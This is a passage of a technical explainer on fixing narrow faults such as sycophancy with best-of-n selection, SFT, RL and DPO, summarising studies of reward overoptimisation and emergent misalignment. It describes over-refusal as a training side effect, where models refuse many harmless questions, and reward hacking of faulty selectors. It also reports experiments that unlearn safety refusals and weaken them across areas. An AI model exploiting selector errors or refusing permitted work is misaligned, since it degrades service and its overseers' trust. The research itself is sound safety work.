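The coefficient C measures how rarely the original model writes the replies that the comparison policy would give. If quality means only the absence of a fault, and the comparison policy is the original model restricted to clean replies, C is 1 divided by the coverage. In the running example, C is 1.25 on easy prompts, 5 on hard ones and infinite on the always-faulty ones. As the number of samples grows, the first term shrinks because the selector has better replies to choose from, while the second grows because the samples expose more of the selector's errors. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows in proportion to √n, so a tighter proof would not remove the second term.

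A sharper result holds for a fault that is either present or absent. The first term then shrinks exponentially with n, and best-of-n is close to optimal if n is about C · log(1/ε), again up to a constant. With ε = 0.05, this is about 4 samples on easy prompts and 15 on hard ones. Using one n for all prompts is therefore a compromise, and developers rarely know a prompt's coverage in advance.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much selection can favour any one reply. The developer sets a constant β. The system draws a batch of replies and finds the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β. It then goes through the replies and accepts each one with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ), or zero if the score is below λ. The first accepted reply goes to the user, and if there is none, the system returns one further draw. With enough samples, the probability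 of a reply y under this procedure is

π₀(y | x) · max(0, r(x, y) − λ)/β.

Selection can make a reply at most roughly 1/β times as probable as before, however many samples the system draws. In the persuasive-reply example, β = 0.4 gives a failure rate of 1.7% even with unlimited samples. The protection weakens as β shrinks, and at β = 0.01 the failure rate is 21%.

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on question sets with checkable answers, using four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. With the smallest reward model, plain best-of-n made the small model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate on school mathematics problems than a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism made it 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, plain best-of-n was slightly ahead, at 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, even though the comparison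 favoured InferenceTimePessimism, which used its best β while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 samples. They suggest this is probably because answers to these problems are either right or wrong, and well-tuned best-of-n is already near-optimal in such cases. Most narrow failures also have right or wrong answers, so the main benefit for them would be protection against choosing too large an n.

### Tuning how hard to select

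Khalaf and colleagues keep the usual selection methods and tune their strength, which they call hedging. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a set of replies with both selector scores and trustworthy scores, perhaps from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use. It converts each selector score to its quantile u among the model's replies, over which the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). If q(u) is the average true quality at quantile u, HedgeTune looks for the n at which the derivative of expected quality is zero:

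∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The search is easy if quality has a single peak as n grows. This is guaranteed if quality rises and then falls as the selector's score increases, which may be common but needs checking. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that expected quality has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose that, in the persuasive-reply example, one reply in 10,000 is an exceptionally good correction that scores above even the persuasive ones. The failure rate would then fall to about 4% at n = 3, rise to about 90% at n = 256 and fall again to almost zero at n = 100,000.

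The temperature in soft best-of-n can be tuned in the same way. In the persuasive-reply example, a temperature of 0.2 gives a failure rate of 4.4% with unlimited samples, close to the 3.7% of ordinary best-of-n at its best n. A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws one reply plus a Poisson-distributed number of additional replies, and returns the one with the highest score. Its single parameter can take any positive value, so it can be tuned more finely than n. If scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score.

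Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and altered the top of the selector's ranking so that higher scores went to worse replies. When this affected only the top 5% of replies, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. A more realistic experiment used 800 test prompts with 12,600 replies each, and small reward models trained on a larger one's judgements, with 25% of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuned soft selection matched the peak quality of best-of-n without the later decline. When higher scores from a reward model meant lower quality across the whole range, the best setting was no selection at all. Both results depend on reliable scores for tuning, which for a narrow failure would have to come from prompts that provoke it.

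### Penalising unfamiliar replies

Another approach lowers the score of replies that look unlike the model's usual output, on the theory that the selector is least reliable on them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call this method caution in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it penalizes all unusual replies equally, including good ones.

Caution trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical replies from the original model. The network does this well on replies like those it has seen and badly on others, so its squared error is a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then returns the reply with the highest value of

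r(x, y) − λ · (squared prediction error).

Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples. They trained the small network only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), so the other two test sets, with harder mathematics and mixed reasoning puzzles, were unfamiliar to the network too. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
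|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and familiarity | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. But on two of the three test sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar reply. The reward model was evidently unreliable on those problems, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much caution would add to a good selector.

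Penalizing unfamiliar replies may also work poorly for some narrow failures. The penalty helps if bad replies are rare and odd, but on the hard prompts in the running example, 80% of the original model's replies agree with the false claim. Because the typical reply is faulty, the penalty could make the selector more likely to choose a faulty one.

### A test with controlled errors

Experiments with language models rarely show exactly where a selector goes wrong. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled the selector's errors by using a simulated robot. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted each sequence's outcome and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors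 only to this simulator, misplacing objects by around 10 cm or making the robot arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

Across 60 tasks, more samples still helped on average. Between n = 1 and n = 75, the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty simulators and to 4.5% with the accurate one. But some groups of tasks did much worse with more samples. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, going from 30 samples to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out such groups because they showed the effect strongly, so they are not typical.

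A strict safety filter did not solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues discarded every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the most progress. With misplaced objects, the number of decisions that still led to an unsafe action rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. A larger batch contains more unsafe actions that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. Some of these also score highly for progress, and no rule that relies only on the same predictions can remove them.

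Soft selection helped modestly at n = 75. Safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with misplaced objects. Each figure is uncertain by about ±3 points, and each gain needed a different degree of softness. Oddly, 53.0% is higher than the 49.8% that ordinary selection reached with the accurate simulator. This may be chance, or some of the benefit may have come from relying less on the scoring rule, which predicted only five control steps ahead even when its physics was right.

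### When the selector supplies the training signal

In best-of-n sampling, n limits the damage a bad selector can do. The formula for the best-of-n distribution implies that no reply can become more than n times as probable as in the original model. With three samples, the persuasive sycophantic replies in the example go from 1% of what users see to at most 3%. Training on the same scores has no such limit. Each update can make these replies a little more common, so later updates reinforce them more often, until they become the model's normal response. The error is then in the weights and can affect every prompt, including those no selector scored.

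Fine-tuning has an advantage over best-of-n when the selector's errors are specific to single replies. Such errors tend to cancel out over many prompts because the same weights are used for all of them, whereas best-of-n selects for new errors on each prompt. Fine-tuning does not have this advantage when the error is systematic, such as a higher score for agreement.

Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy during the RL stage of Claude 2's training. Biased feedback on users' arguments and repetition of users' mistakes both increased, although best-of-n with the same reward model had reduced the repetition. The results are not directly comparable because the two experiments started from different models. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before RL began, so the reward model was not the only cause.

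In DPO, any bias in the choice of better and worse replies can affect the result. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The RL formula fitted well, but the best-of-n formula fitted about equally well. In runs that allowed the model to move far from the original, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO, a related method that uses a different loss.

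Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the trained model ranked the pairs was clearly related to the quality of its summaries. Someone who trains against a faulty signal therefore has to test samples from intermediate versions of the model and keep the best version. With best-of-n, the equivalent fix is to lower n or replace the selector.

Developers can also update the selector during training, by collecting new judgements on the replies that the current model writes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their RL formula. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

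k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd to the gain from a single round. They did not test this extrapolation, which assumes that new judgements correct the selector's errors. If the people or models giving those judgements also prefer agreeable replies, each new selector will have the same bias.

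## How fine-tuning lowers a failure rate

Unlike best-of-n sampling, fine-tuning raises the model's coverage, so a single reply is more likely to be clean. Suppose training raised coverage in the running example from 0.8 to 0.95 on easy prompts and from 0.2 to 0.8 on hard ones, but didn't change it on the always-faulty prompts. The failure rate with one sample per prompt would fall from 33% to 12%, about what best-of-n achieves with four samples and a perfect selector.

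### Building the training set

The developer starts from a description of the fault and collects prompts that trigger it. For sycophancy, these prompts would contain false claims on many subjects and in many tones, from a passing remark to angry insistence, because a model trained on only one kind of pressure may learn to resist only that kind.

The training set also needs harmless prompts that resemble the triggers but call for the opposite response. For example, a user who points out a real mistake in the model's last answer uses much the same words as one who pushes a false claim. If every user in the training set were wrong, the model could do well by contradicting everyone.

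Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes this problem in a small Portuguese-language model. One version, trained on 1,539 refusals and only 345 other examples, refused all 16 harmful requests in a quick test but also half of the 34 harmless ones. The final version, trained with 1,980 non-refusal examples, refused 15 of the harmful requests and 4 of the harmless ones. In a larger test, it refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests and 97.2% of 218 harmful ones, up from roughly 1–3% of the harmful ones before this training.

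Next, the developer needs good replies to all these prompts. People or a stronger model can write them. The model being fine-tuned can often write them too if the developer makes the task easier. For example, it might answer correctly when asked plainly whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The developer can then pair that answer with the original prompt, in which the user insists that the wall is visible.

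The remaining steps are to choose a loss, train the model, and test it on new prompts, including kinds of trigger that the training set left out.

### What each loss changes

A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For one token of an example reply, *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the logits as

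π − e,

where π lists the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and e has a 1 for the example's token and 0 for the others. Training moves against the gradient. It raises the logit of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own token's probability. Suppose the example reply opens with "Actually", to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, while it gives "Yes" 0.9. The upward push on "Actually" is 0.99 and the downward push on "Yes" is 0.9. Tokens that the model already predicts well hardly change.

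RL uses an update called the policy gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes it in the same notation as SFT, which makes the difference easy to see. The two methods move the weights in these directions:

SFT: average of ∇ log π(y\* | x) over the example replies y\*

RL: average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own replies y

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of reply y to prompt x. SFT can raise the probability of any text the developer supplies, while RL can directly reinforce only replies the model has just written. The KL penalty, if there is one, pulls the model back towards the original.

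For DPO, the direction for one pair of replies is

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)],

where the margin m is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss from the introduction, the better reply's β log ratio minus the worse reply's. The margin is zero before training, so σ(−m) starts at 0.5. It shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair that already has a large margin has little further effect.

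Any of these losses can update all the weights, but many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model computes with

W + (α/r) · BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer chooses a small rank r, and α is a fixed scaling constant. Menezes and colleagues used r = 32 and α = 64, so for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix in their model, they trained about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Because the output of BA depends on at most r independent directions in the matrix's input, LoRA limits how complicated the change to each matrix can be, but not how strong the change is or which prompts it affects.

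### Learning when clean replies are rare

Imagine a model with one adjustable number, θ, and one prompt. It gives a clean reply with probability p = σ(θ) and a faulty one otherwise. If clean replies score 1 and faulty ones 0, RL maximises the average score, which is p. SFT on a clean example maximises log p. The expected gradients are

RL: dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

SFT: d(log p)/dθ = (1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

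| Coverage p | RL gradient | SFT gradient | Chance that 8 samples include a clean reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.8% |

SFT and RL learn at similar speeds on easy prompts. When coverage, p, is 0.001, the SFT gradient is a thousand times larger than the RL gradient. With very small steps at the same learning rate, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 7.9 units of training time with SFT and 1,013 with RL. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 takes 2.1 units with SFT and 6.5 with RL. As the starting p falls, training time grows roughly in proportion to log(1/p) for SFT and to 1/p for RL.

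These RL figures are calculated as if the training software could draw unlimited samples and so knew the exact gradient. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, tested this case with classifiers that had few enough possible answers to compute the exact gradient. They first trained each classifier to spread its probability over several labels per input, then rewarded a single label. On inputs where the classifier had learned to treat the rewarded label as very unlikely, RL made little progress in a reasonable time, while SFT learned quickly. The paper also proves that a prompt's expected RL gradient vanishes as the standard deviation of its scores approaches zero, whatever the average score, so RL gets no gradient from a prompt on which the model is always sycophantic.

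In practice, RL estimates the gradient from a few samples. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws a group of replies to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If every reply in the group is faulty, all the differences are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports little or no improvement from GRPO on reasoning problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard mathematics problems often stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable.

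Changing how RL weights the samples can help when clean replies are rare. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the update by the number of successful samples instead of the total number drawn. In the one-parameter example with 16 samples, this raises the expected gradient at p = 0.001 from 0.001 to 0.016. The expected gradient approaches the SFT gradient as the number of samples grows. In an image-classification experiment that started from a low success rate, ordinary RL made almost no progress, even with many samples per image, while the reweighted version nearly matched training on the correct labels. The reweighted version still learns nothing from a prompt if all the samples fail.

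Zhu and colleagues try to learn from failed attempts. They found that failed attempts at problems the model later solved tended to show more uncertainty in their opening tokens. Their method penalises such attempts more strongly than others, on the theory that the model can still easily change course there. It raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on one mathematics competition and 6.6 on another. Each competition has only 30 problems, however, so the method solved three more problems on the first and two more on the second.

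Partial credit can also get RL started. In the programming experiments of *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), no sampled program passed all its tests at first, so the reward was the fraction of tests passed. This gave the model something to learn from, though progress soon levelled off. Training then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs, and given enough attempts, the model came to solve nearly all the problems. For sycophancy, a judge could similarly give half marks to a reply that expresses doubt without correcting the user. The model might then settle on vague replies, so the developer would eventually have to stop giving half marks.

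A small amount of SFT before RL may be the simplest fix, because SFT only has to make clean replies common enough for RL to reinforce them. On a question-answering dataset, Razin and colleagues reached an average reward of 0.54 with SFT followed by RL, compared with 0.10 for RL alone. Using only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the SFT steps still gave 96% of the reward reached with the full SFT phase. Their models were small and are now old, but the result agrees with the gradient calculation.

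### How a correction spreads between prompts

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training on examples from one group of prompts can also correct failures on another. With best-of-n sampling, finding a good reply to one prompt doesn't improve replies to the next, because each prompt is handled separately.

We can extend the one-parameter model to show this. Let coverage on each prompt be σ(a + b), where a is a general tendency to correct users, shared by all prompts and starting at zero, and b depends on the kind of prompt. A softmax model gives every reply some probability above zero, so suppose that the always-faulty prompts actually have a coverage of 0.001, too low for ordinary testing to detect.

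| | Original model | a = 5 | a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage on easy prompts | 0.8 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |
| Coverage on hard prompts | 0.2 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Coverage on always-faulty prompts | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.749 |
| Overall failure rate | 33.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% |

At the start of RL, the always-faulty prompts supply only 0.03% of the gradient on a, and the easy prompts supply most of the rest. Because all prompts share a, training on the easy prompts also improves replies to the always-faulty ones, from which RL could at first learn almost nothing directly. By a = 5, about 13% of replies to the formerly always-faulty prompts are clean, and these prompts supply about half of the gradient.

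Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, observed this kind of spread in a small language model. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. The model never found the path in graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. Four RL methods, including three designed for hard tasks, left its success rate at zero. But a model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes each solved about 65% of the larger graphs, and one trained on an equal mix of both sizes solved about 85%.

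The choice of easier examples mattered. Graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer. Graphs with short paths did not help either, because the model could solve them by look-up. For sycophancy, mild prompts might similarly teach a model to correct only users who don't insist.

Shared weights can also slow learning. *POPE* (2026) describes "ray interference", in which the mechanisms that spread learning between related problems slow it down when the problems are unrelated or differ greatly in success rate. Training on prompts the model already handles well can then slow improvement on the others.

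Whether fine-tuning also fixes the 5% of prompts in the running example that always produce faulty answers depends on why they fail. If the model knows the right answer but agrees because the user sounds insistent, training on examples from the easy and hard prompts may be enough, and the overall failure rate could fall below the 5% at which best-of-n levels off. If the model has learned the facts wrongly, making it more willing to correct users won't teach it the right ones. SFT on outside demonstrations can teach each fact separately, but correcting a false belief about the Great Wall will do little to correct one about medicine.

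The training set also needs look-alikes because the parameter is shared. Suppose the original model contradicts 1% of users who are right, and that this rate also depends on a. Raising a to 5 would increase the rate to 60%. Training on look-alikes penalises that increase and favours changes that distinguish true claims from false ones. Harmful behaviour can also spread to unrelated prompts through shared weights.

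### A3, an automated pipeline

An AI agent can carry out this whole process from a single example of the fault, as Zhang, Sleight and Benton showed in *A3* (2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. A3 turns the example into a hypothesis about what kind of prompt triggers the fault. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 prompts that should trigger the fault and 20 harmless counterparts, and measures how the model responds to both. The agent reviews all previous results before choosing a new hypothesis, which changes at most two things about an earlier one. Ten rounds, with five or six hypotheses each, produce more than 1,000 prompts of each type.

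A3 divides the hypotheses into training, validation and test sets, with the test set containing hypotheses that differ substantially from those in training, such as the most complicated ones. A second agent then runs SFT with LoRA up to 30 times, adjusting the learning rate, the LoRA settings and the weight of each hypothesis based on earlier results. To preserve the model's other abilities, the agent also mixes in general prompts paired with the model's original replies. The goal was a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, with as few false positives as possible.

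In most of the sycophancy test conversations, a user rejected a correct answer. A false positive meant that the model stood firm when the user was right. On the final test, the fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B had a failure rate of 5.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. When A3 put 20 selected examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, the failure rate was 35% and the false-positive rate was 2.3%.

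The 5.3% rate narrowly misses the target, and it was measured on prompts that A3 itself generated. On the independent sycophancy test that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. This is a real improvement, but the remaining 42% suggests that A3 removed less of the fault than its own test indicates. Scores on two tests of academic knowledge changed by no more than the margin of error.

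Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix political bias. They trained the model to present opposing views on political questions but to answer plain factual questions without hedging. Its score on an outside test of neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and its academic knowledge again showed no clear change.

The third fault was vulnerability to nested jailbreaks, which combine several tricks in one request for harmful content. A3 also reduced this fault and outperformed a simpler method. That method generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst replies, and ran SFT on corrected versions. It left a failure rate of 12.7% on the final test, with 0.9% false positives. On validation prompts, which followed the same hypotheses as A3's training data, the failure rate was 19% and the false positive rate was 8.3%.

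In another comparison, SFT on an earlier research group's sycophancy data made Qwen more sycophantic. But the comparison used the training settings that had worked best for A3's data, which put the older data at a disadvantage.

A3 worked less well on another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, Llama's score on one knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, the agent made general prompts 85% of the training data, and the sycophancy rate then fell by only a little over 2 points.

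### When training metrics improve but replies do not

A3 tested each version by having it write replies. Training metrics can be a poor substitute for this test. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times without success before SFT worked. In one attempt, on an earlier generation of their model, each pair consisted of a refusal and a harmful reply that the model had written. By the end of training, DPO's accuracy on these pairs was close to 100% and the average margin was 1.03. Yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four from the training set.

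This can happen because DPO's accuracy measures relative change. A pair counts as correct if training has multiplied the refusal's probability by a larger factor than the harmful reply's, even if the refusal is still far less likely. In this run, the refusals contributed 0.85 to the margin. With β = 0.1, the log-probability of a refusal had therefore risen by 8.5 on average, making it about 5,000 times as likely. But a refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only about five in a million.

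Fine-tuning may also make a refusal more probable without making the model more likely to start one. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens. If each of the last 39 becomes 1.24 times as probable, the whole refusal becomes about 4,400 times as probable, even if the probability of the first token doesn't change. The model learns to predict those later tokens with the refusal's opening words already supplied, but in use it has to write the opening itself. If it still begins with "Sure", it never reaches the part that training improved.

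Menezes and colleagues give much the same explanation, though they do not report how individual tokens changed. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for it in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They found that models are least certain about the first tokens of a reply, and that those tokens strongly influence the quality of the rest. DPO's margin is a plain sum of the changes over all tokens, so changes to a few important tokens at the start can have little effect on it.

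In SFT, the push on each token depends on that token's own probability, so an unlikely first word gets a push close to the maximum until the model learns it. In DPO, the factor σ(−m) scales the push on the whole pair. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.26 at a margin of 1.03, so the push on the first word weakens even if that word has not become more likely.

The experiment is weak evidence against DPO in general. Training lasted only 153 steps at a low learning rate, and the margin of 1.03 could have grown, since margins have no upper limit. Longer or stronger training might have changed the opening words. The successful SFT run also used different data and a newer version of the model, so the two runs are not directly comparable.

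Xiao and colleagues address this by cutting both replies in each pair to the length of the shorter one, which gives the opening more weight. They measured the effect with AlpacaEval 2, an automated test that compares a model's replies with a reference model's. For a version of Llama-3-8B that had only been through SFT, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 16.9% with ordinary DPO to 28.4% with the shortened replies. For a version that had already had more extensive training, the adjusted rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. These tests measure general helpfulness, and it is unknown whether the change would have helped the Portuguese model refuse harmful requests.

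## What else fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can change a model's replies to prompts unrelated to the fault, because it changes weights that all prompts share. For example, training a model to correct false claims may make it worse at arithmetic or more likely to refuse harmless questions, and nobody will notice without testing for it. The side effects of best-of-n sampling come only from what the selector favours.

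### Why a correction spreads

A training loss only scores replies to the prompts in the training set, and nothing in it limits the new behaviour to those prompts. A linear model shows how the behaviour gets out. Give each prompt x a list of numeric features φ(x), and let the logit of the trained behaviour be w · φ(x), where w is the list of weights. One SFT step on prompt x changes w by η(1 − p)φ(x), where η is the learning rate and p is the current probability of the behaviour. The logit on any other prompt x′ then changes by

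η(1 − p) · [φ(x) · φ(x′)].

Training on one prompt affects another more when the two share more features. All prompts to a chat model share some features, because the software wraps each question in a template that includes a system message and markers for whose turn it is. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse finance questions. For simplicity, assume that all finance questions have the same features, that the template supplies 60% of φ · φ, and that other questions share only the template with them. If training raises the refusal logit on finance questions from −4 to 4 (from a 2% to a 98% chance of refusal), it also raises the logit on every other question from −4 to 0.8, which is a 69% chance. Adding other questions with ordinary answers to the training data would push the template's contribution back down, so that refusal depended mostly on the finance features.

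Zhao, Wu and colleagues found in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that real models do something similar. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on wrong financial advice, after which it also gave bad replies to unrelated questions. A language model judge gave those replies an average alignment score of 40.8 out of 100. The researchers then replaced the fine-tuned model's internal record of the template tokens before the question (the "keys and values" that attention uses to process later tokens) with the original model's record of them. This raised the score to 90.4, with the question and weights unchanged. Replacing the record of the same number of tokens in the question helped less.

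Much of the bad behaviour had therefore become attached to text that appears in every prompt. The exact place varies, and in Qwen3-8B it was the template tokens after the question. When Zhao and colleagues trained models with no tokens before the question, the behaviour could still spread, apparently through the tokens after the question, so removing part of the template does not reliably stop it.

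### Loss of earlier abilities

Training a model on something new can make it lose old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A repair can cause it, as the A3 pipeline did in Llama before the agent added more general prompts. How much a model forgets depends on where the training replies come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using both SFT and RL on the same prompts for each task. They tried dozens of settings and tracked scores on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge and programming. With RL, scores on these tests hardly moved as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered the unrelated scores much more, especially after the mathematics training.

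To predict the loss, they settled on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts. (They average over the original model's replies, so the divergence runs in the opposite direction from the RL penalty in the introduction.) In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL together. In the language models it explained 71%, which is still a lot for a measurement that doesn't require testing the old abilities.

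A task usually has many acceptable replies. RL reinforces the ones the model already tends to write, so the model stays close to where it started, whereas the developer's SFT examples may be far from that starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in the toy experiment by calculating the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions and running SFT on them. This caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on data from an RL-trained model also caused about as little forgetting as RL did. The algorithm seems to matter less than the distribution the model is trained towards. For a sycophancy repair, this is a reason to prefer corrections in the model's own words, because corrections written by a person or another model also train it towards a different vocabulary, length and tone.

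Fine-tuning on correct examples from an outside source can damage a model's replies to unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 good answers in one of four fields. Before training, a judge rated 1.1% of the model's replies to general questions as incoherent. This rose to 10.7% after training on programming answers, 9.6% after security advice and 5.5% after legal advice, but did not rise after medical advice (0.7%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of the fields means little, but chance is unlikely to explain three increases this large.

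### Refusal of harmless requests

Zhao and colleagues also trained models in three behaviours that a company might want: refusing finance questions, abstaining from legal ones, and calling a search tool for medical ones. Training these behaviours is much closer to repairing a model than training on bad advice is. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared on the intended topic and on unrelated questions. The last column gives results with a defence that holds the template's influence in place, explained later in this section.

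| Trained behaviour | On topic | Off topic, plain SFT | Off topic, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse finance questions | 100% | 91% | 47% |
| Abstain from legal questions | 100% | 68% | 20% |
| Search for medical questions | 96% | 52% | 29% |

A developer who tested the first model only on finance questions would have given it a perfect score, but it refused nearly everything. Even with the defence, it refused almost half of the unrelated questions.

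Style spreads in the same way. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions with just a name or a short phrase. Its replies to general questions then averaged 17 words, compared with 253 when the researchers restored the original model's record of the template. A factual test would not detect the harm to a person who asks for help with a difficult decision and gets a one-word answer.

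Adding examples of good refusals to protect a model's safety can also make it reject harmless queries. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) found in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* that this happened when there were too many safety examples. The small Portuguese model had a similar problem when most of its training examples were refusals.

### Weakened safety behaviour

The opposite problem is that a model may stop refusing requests it should refuse, even if its new training data is harmless. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, mixing in different numbers of safe replies to harmful requests. They then scored the model's replies to harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average score was 2.37 with no safe replies in the training data, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random and 0.57 with 1,000. With 150 clear refusals spread evenly across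 kinds of harm, it was 1.19. These comparisons show how much protection the safe replies gave, but not how much safety the model lost by training on the ordinary instructions.

A closer parallel to a narrow repair comes from Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. A company might reasonably want a model that answers security researchers but still refuses other dangerous requests, so they tried to remove refusals in one area only. They collected the model's own refusals there and trained it with the half of DPO that deals with the worse reply:

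−(2/β) · log σ( −β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ),

where y is the refusal. The loss falls as the refusal becomes less likely, and the training set contains no harmful answers. The table gives refusal rates for Mistral 7B, in per cent. "Safety" here means one of the seven areas they tested, a collection of generally dangerous requests.

| | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
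| Original model | 67.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 28.0 |
| Cybersecurity refusals removed | 6.0 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 28.0 |
| Safety refusals removed | 10.0 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 9.5 |
| Safety refusals removed, others retrained | 69.5 | 40.9 | 56.5 | 18.0 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals lowered refusals by 30 points in one neighbouring area and by little elsewhere. Removing safety refusals weakened refusals in every area. Cybersecurity refusals fell by 57 points, about as much as the targeted safety refusals. For the last row, the researchers added SFT on ordinary instructions and on refusals from the other areas. Cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but bias and privacy refusals recovered only partly.

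Before this training, Mushtaq and colleagues compared Mistral's internal representations of the areas at an early layer, where the decision to refuse seems to form. Cybersecurity overlapped mostly with safety, and safety overlapped with every other area. The damage from training followed the same pattern. Two interventions are too few to establish that overlap predicts damage, but the comparison takes little compute and could help a developer decide which other behaviours to watch.

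Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers written by another model removed slightly more of Qwen's safety refusals than unlearning did. But it lowered Qwen's score on a broad knowledge test from 71.7 to 65.5, whereas unlearning left it at 71.5. This fits the finding that models forget more when trained on replies they didn't write themselves, although the two methods also used different losses, which may have contributed to the difference.

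### Less variety in replies

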